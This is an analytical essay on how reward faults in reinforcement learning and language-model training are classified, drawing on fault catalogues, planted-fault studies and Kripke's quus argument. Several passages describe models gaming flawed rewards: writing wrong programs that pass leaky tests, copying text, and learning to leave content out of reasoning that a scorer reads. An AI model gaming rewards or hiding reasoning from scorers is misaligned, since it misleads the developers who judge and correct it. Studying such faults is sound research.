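Researchers who catalogue faults in reinforcement-learning programs have not agreed on how to classify reward errors. Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021), in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, reviewed 761 questions and issue reports from Stack Overflow and GitHub. They found 11 types of fault specific to such programs, none of them in the reward function. The types fall into four groups: interacting with the environment, exploring it, updating the neural networks, and the networks' output layer.

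Nikanjam and colleagues had excluded ordinary programming errors, which can occur in any software, from their catalogue. They then surveyed 19 developers and researchers, three of whom raised problems with defining the task, including its reward function. The team decided that such problems were not directly related to faults in programs. A reversed sign would therefore be excluded as an ordinary programming error, and the Lego reward as a problem of definition. Supporters of a separate category can take some encouragement from this, because the team excluded the two for different reasons.

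Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, planted faults in programs to see whether tests would detect them. One fault adds random noise to the "true reward" before the agent receives it. They class it as an environment-level fault, along with faults that might come from bad sensors or deliberate attacks. Another reverses the order of the rewards the agent has received, so that the agent connects them with the wrong experiences. They class this one as an agent-level fault, along with developers' coding errors. Both faults damage a sound reward after the environment has produced it, and none of the listed faults changes the reward function itself.

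*μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), a later catalogue built from 2,787 posts and code changes, does have a category for reward functions. It includes both planning mistakes, such as a reward that the agent receives too rarely to learn from, and errors in carrying out a plan. One error of the second kind involves potential-based shaping, whose bonuses cancel over an episode only if every final state has a potential of zero. If a programmer gives a potential of 5 to finishing near the goal and 1 to finishing far away, then, ignoring the discount, the agent earns 4 more points for finishing near the goal than far away, which can change which policy is best. A developer who wanted shaping to leave the best policy unchanged would call that a bug, but a designer may have planned for a reward to be rare.

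Two researchers labelled each post by the kind of fault it described, and at first they often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.546 before discussing their labels and 0.926 afterwards. The usual minimum is 0.667. These scores cover all kinds of fault, not just those in the reward, but the early disagreement suggests that the categories are not obvious even to the people who design them.

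For language models, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, sort reward faults by their symptoms. They planted 16 types of fault in 768 training runs on an arithmetic-style task. Three of the types concern the reward: it becomes too high, it falls towards zero, or the model exploits a flaw in it without solving the task. This scheme would struggle with the 2019 sign error, because the reward in that run presumably rose as it does in a healthy one. Symptoms are also weak evidence of causes when a fault is subtle. The team's diagnostic program scored 85.5% at naming the type of fault when the faults were obvious, and 42.2% when they were mild. (The score, called macro-F1, combines missed faults and false diagnoses and gives each type equal weight.)

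### A planned test of bug fixing

Explanations of an agent's behaviour might help developers find the cause of a fault. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) have designed a study to test this in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, but they have not run it yet. They plan to break agents deliberately, have an AI coding agent repair them using one explanation method at a time, and measure how well the repaired agents perform. One such method splits the reward into its components, and another marks which parts of the input influenced a decision. The researchers suggest a separate study with about 12 people to find out how far the results would carry over to humans.

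If P stands for an agent's performance on the task, the repair score is

score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. If the clean agent earns 20 points, the broken one 5 and the repaired one 14, the score is 9/15, or 0.6. Some attempts will have no explanation method, and the researchers will subtract the average score of those attempts to see what each method adds. In other attempts, the coding agent will get a plain description of the fault, which shows roughly how much a perfect explanation could help. They predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for some fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause.

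Several of the planned faults have almost the same symptom. In a small grid world, an agent should collect large treasures worth 10 points in preference to small ones worth 1. It will settle for small treasures after any of these changes:

- **Clipping:** The training program cuts every reward down to a maximum, typically 1, so both treasures pay the same.
- **A changed constant:** The large treasure pays 1.5 points instead of 10.
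- **A low discount:** Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.3 instead of 0.99. A large treasure two steps further away than a small one is then worth 10 × 0.3² = 0.9, less than the 1 point for the small one.

A developer who only watched the agent could not tell these apart. Reading the code would not always help either, because many programmers would use clipping on purpose.

The researchers will always know which version is right, because they start from a working program and then break it. The same is true of the other studies that plant faults. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that their list may not represent the bugs in deployed systems, where bugs often depend on the details of a particular project. Outside such experiments, developers usually have no correct version to compare with.

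### Kripke's adding machine

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a deeper difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He invented an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has given answers that fit both plus and quus. Kripke asks what makes it true that they meant plus rather than quus.

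Kripke raises a related question about machines. Suppose a calculator returns 5 for 68 + 57. It has malfunctioned if its designer built it to add, but it is working correctly if the designer wanted it to compute quus. Taking it apart doesn't settle which is true, because even if a wire melted, the designer could have planned for that. Kripke argues that people decide what counts as a malfunction by referring to the program the designer intended, which the machine's behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

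Suppose a team inherits an answer parser with no documentation, comments or tests. When the stored answer is 7, the parser accepts "7" but rejects "7." with a trailing period.

| Rule the programmer may have had in mind | Is rejecting "7." a bug? |
|---|---|
| Accept any answer with the right value | Yes |
| Accept the right value only in the format that the prompt asked for | Only if the prompt allowed a period |
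| Accept only text identical to the stored answer | No |

By running the parser on a thousand more answers, the team would learn more about what it does, but not which of these rules it was supposed to follow. For answers in scientific notation, such as 1.2 × 10³, *Where the Verifier Fails* reports acceptance rates from 0% to 100% across four verifiers. Xin writes that each verifier behaves as designed, but that the differences are undocumented. If so, it is hard to see how an outsider could know the design. Silent bugs, which produce wrong results without crashing, raise the same problem in other machine-learning software. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that no universal test can catch them all, because the correct result depends on the function, its input and the context in which a program calls it.

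A written rule does not always help. Boehm quotes a 1961 warning about untestable requirements, with the example "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it." The rule "reward correct answers" is nearly as vague until someone specifies which forms of an answer count. He also quotes a student's account of a project whose specification was written only after the program was complete. A specification that only describes finished code cannot show that the code is wrong. Something similar happened with the walking robot Ant. A fault had been setting its contact penalty to zero, and the maintainers later dropped the penalty from their default formula.

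The specification can also be at fault. Gou and Lu found that if a programmer followed their own written specification for the link between environment and trainer, the server logged a total reward of 0.

Kripke's argument shows that calling something a bug always involves a claim about what somebody intended, but it doesn't make the category useless. That claim can be easy to support. OpenAI instructed labelers to reject explicit text, so the designers clearly didn't want a program that sought it out. With the undocumented parser, there may be no intention to discover. If its programmer never thought about periods, even an honest answer from them today would be a new decision rather than a report of what they had intended.

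This weakens the argument's initial advantage. A critic can prove that code contains a reward bug without debating what the designers should have wanted, but still needs evidence of what they meant by their rule.

### Causes and locations

A more basic objection to treating bugs as a rival to the other two readings is that "bug" describes how a fault came about, while "objective" and "channel" describe where it is. The same failure can therefore be both a bug and a failure of the objective.

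Avižienis and colleagues avoid this confusion by classifying every fault from eight viewpoints, including whether the person responsible acted deliberately and whether the fault lies inside or outside the system. Each viewpoint has two options, which gives 256 possible combinations, and they consider 31 of them likely. A fault can therefore be classified by both its cause and its location.

The grid below does the same for six cases from training, using two kinds of cause and four locations. The three questions after the grid have conflicting answers in the cases marked "mixed".

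| Cause | In the rule, labels or tests | In the text sent to the scorer | In the scoring calculation | After the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | | Reasoning shown to reward code (mixed) | Rejection over whitespace or a period | Sign error |
| Planning mistake | Leaky unit tests (mixed); copying summarizer | | Tolerance that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 (mixed) | |

Slips appear in three columns, and the scoring calculation contains both kinds of cause. Other cases would fill the empty cells. A typing error in an answer key is a slip in the rule's data. Claude Opus 4's exposed reasoning seems to have come from unclear priorities, so it is closer to a planning mistake about what the scorer should receive. Clipping the treasures is a planning mistake that takes effect after the score. So knowing that a bug was a slip does not tell a developer where to look for it.

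Some of these placements are uncertain. A tester who leaves out an important case may have forgotten it or may have thought the other cases were enough. The labelers who chose copied summaries to save time fit neither row well. Reason's term "violation", meaning a deliberate departure from a procedure, may fit their choice better.

Each case also has an answer to three questions:

| Case | Where was the signal last correct? | Would the designers disown the code on reading it? | Must the model find a trigger? |
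|---|---|---|---|
| Sign error | In the reward model's score | Yes | No |
| Rejection over whitespace or a period | In the stated rule, if it covers these differences | Yes, under the same condition | No |
| Tolerance | In the rule "reward correct answers" | No | Yes, a near miss on a large number |
| Leaky unit tests | In the description of the task | No | Yes, a wrong program that passes |
| Reasoning shown to reward code | In the model's output, before the code prepared it for scoring | Yes | Not for the exposure, but for a change in reward |
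| Copying summarizer | In the researchers' intention | No | Yes, copying |

An implementation error is clearest when the stated rule was right, the designers would say the code was not what they intended, and the fault affects rewards without the model having to discover it. The sign error, which reversed every score from the start, meets all three conditions. The copying summarizer, from the same project, meets none of them, although the model needed little exploration to find its strategy because the original model already copied sometimes.

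The whitespace case fits the same pattern as the sign error if the stated rule covers periods and line breaks. The model does not have to find a trigger, because ordinary correct answers lose their reward.

The answers for the tolerance are mixed because its code departs from "reward correct answers" but is what its programmer chose. The programmer would probably defend the line of code if shown it, but might well change it after seeing it reward an answer of 10,001 arrangements when the right number is 10,000. If the designers had written the tolerance into their rule, their intention would have been the last point at which the signal was correct, and all three answers would indicate a bad rule.

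The only fault in leaky unit tests is that there are too few of them. *Where the Verifier Fails* cites Rajan's finding that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software repairs, accept incorrect repairs. The model is wrongly rewarded only if it writes an incorrect program that happens to pass, but it may do that without learning any trick, as in Zhang's training run.

A bug that lets reward code read the model's reasoning seems to be an implementation error, because the designers would disown the code and the model's output was fine until the program prepared it for scoring. But the bug changes the reward only if the scorer reacts to something in the reasoning, and the model can learn to leave that out, much as it would learn to exploit a badly chosen rule.

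Anthropic's account of this case shows how much the label "error" depends on what the developer planned. The company states that it does not train against its models' reasoning, and in April 2026 it listed two exceptions for Claude Mythos Preview. One was the fault that gave reward code access to the reasoning. The other was a set of filters that had access to earlier models' reasoning when selecting examples for Mythos Preview to imitate. Both allowed the content of reasoning to influence training, but Anthropic called only the reward code's access a "technical error".
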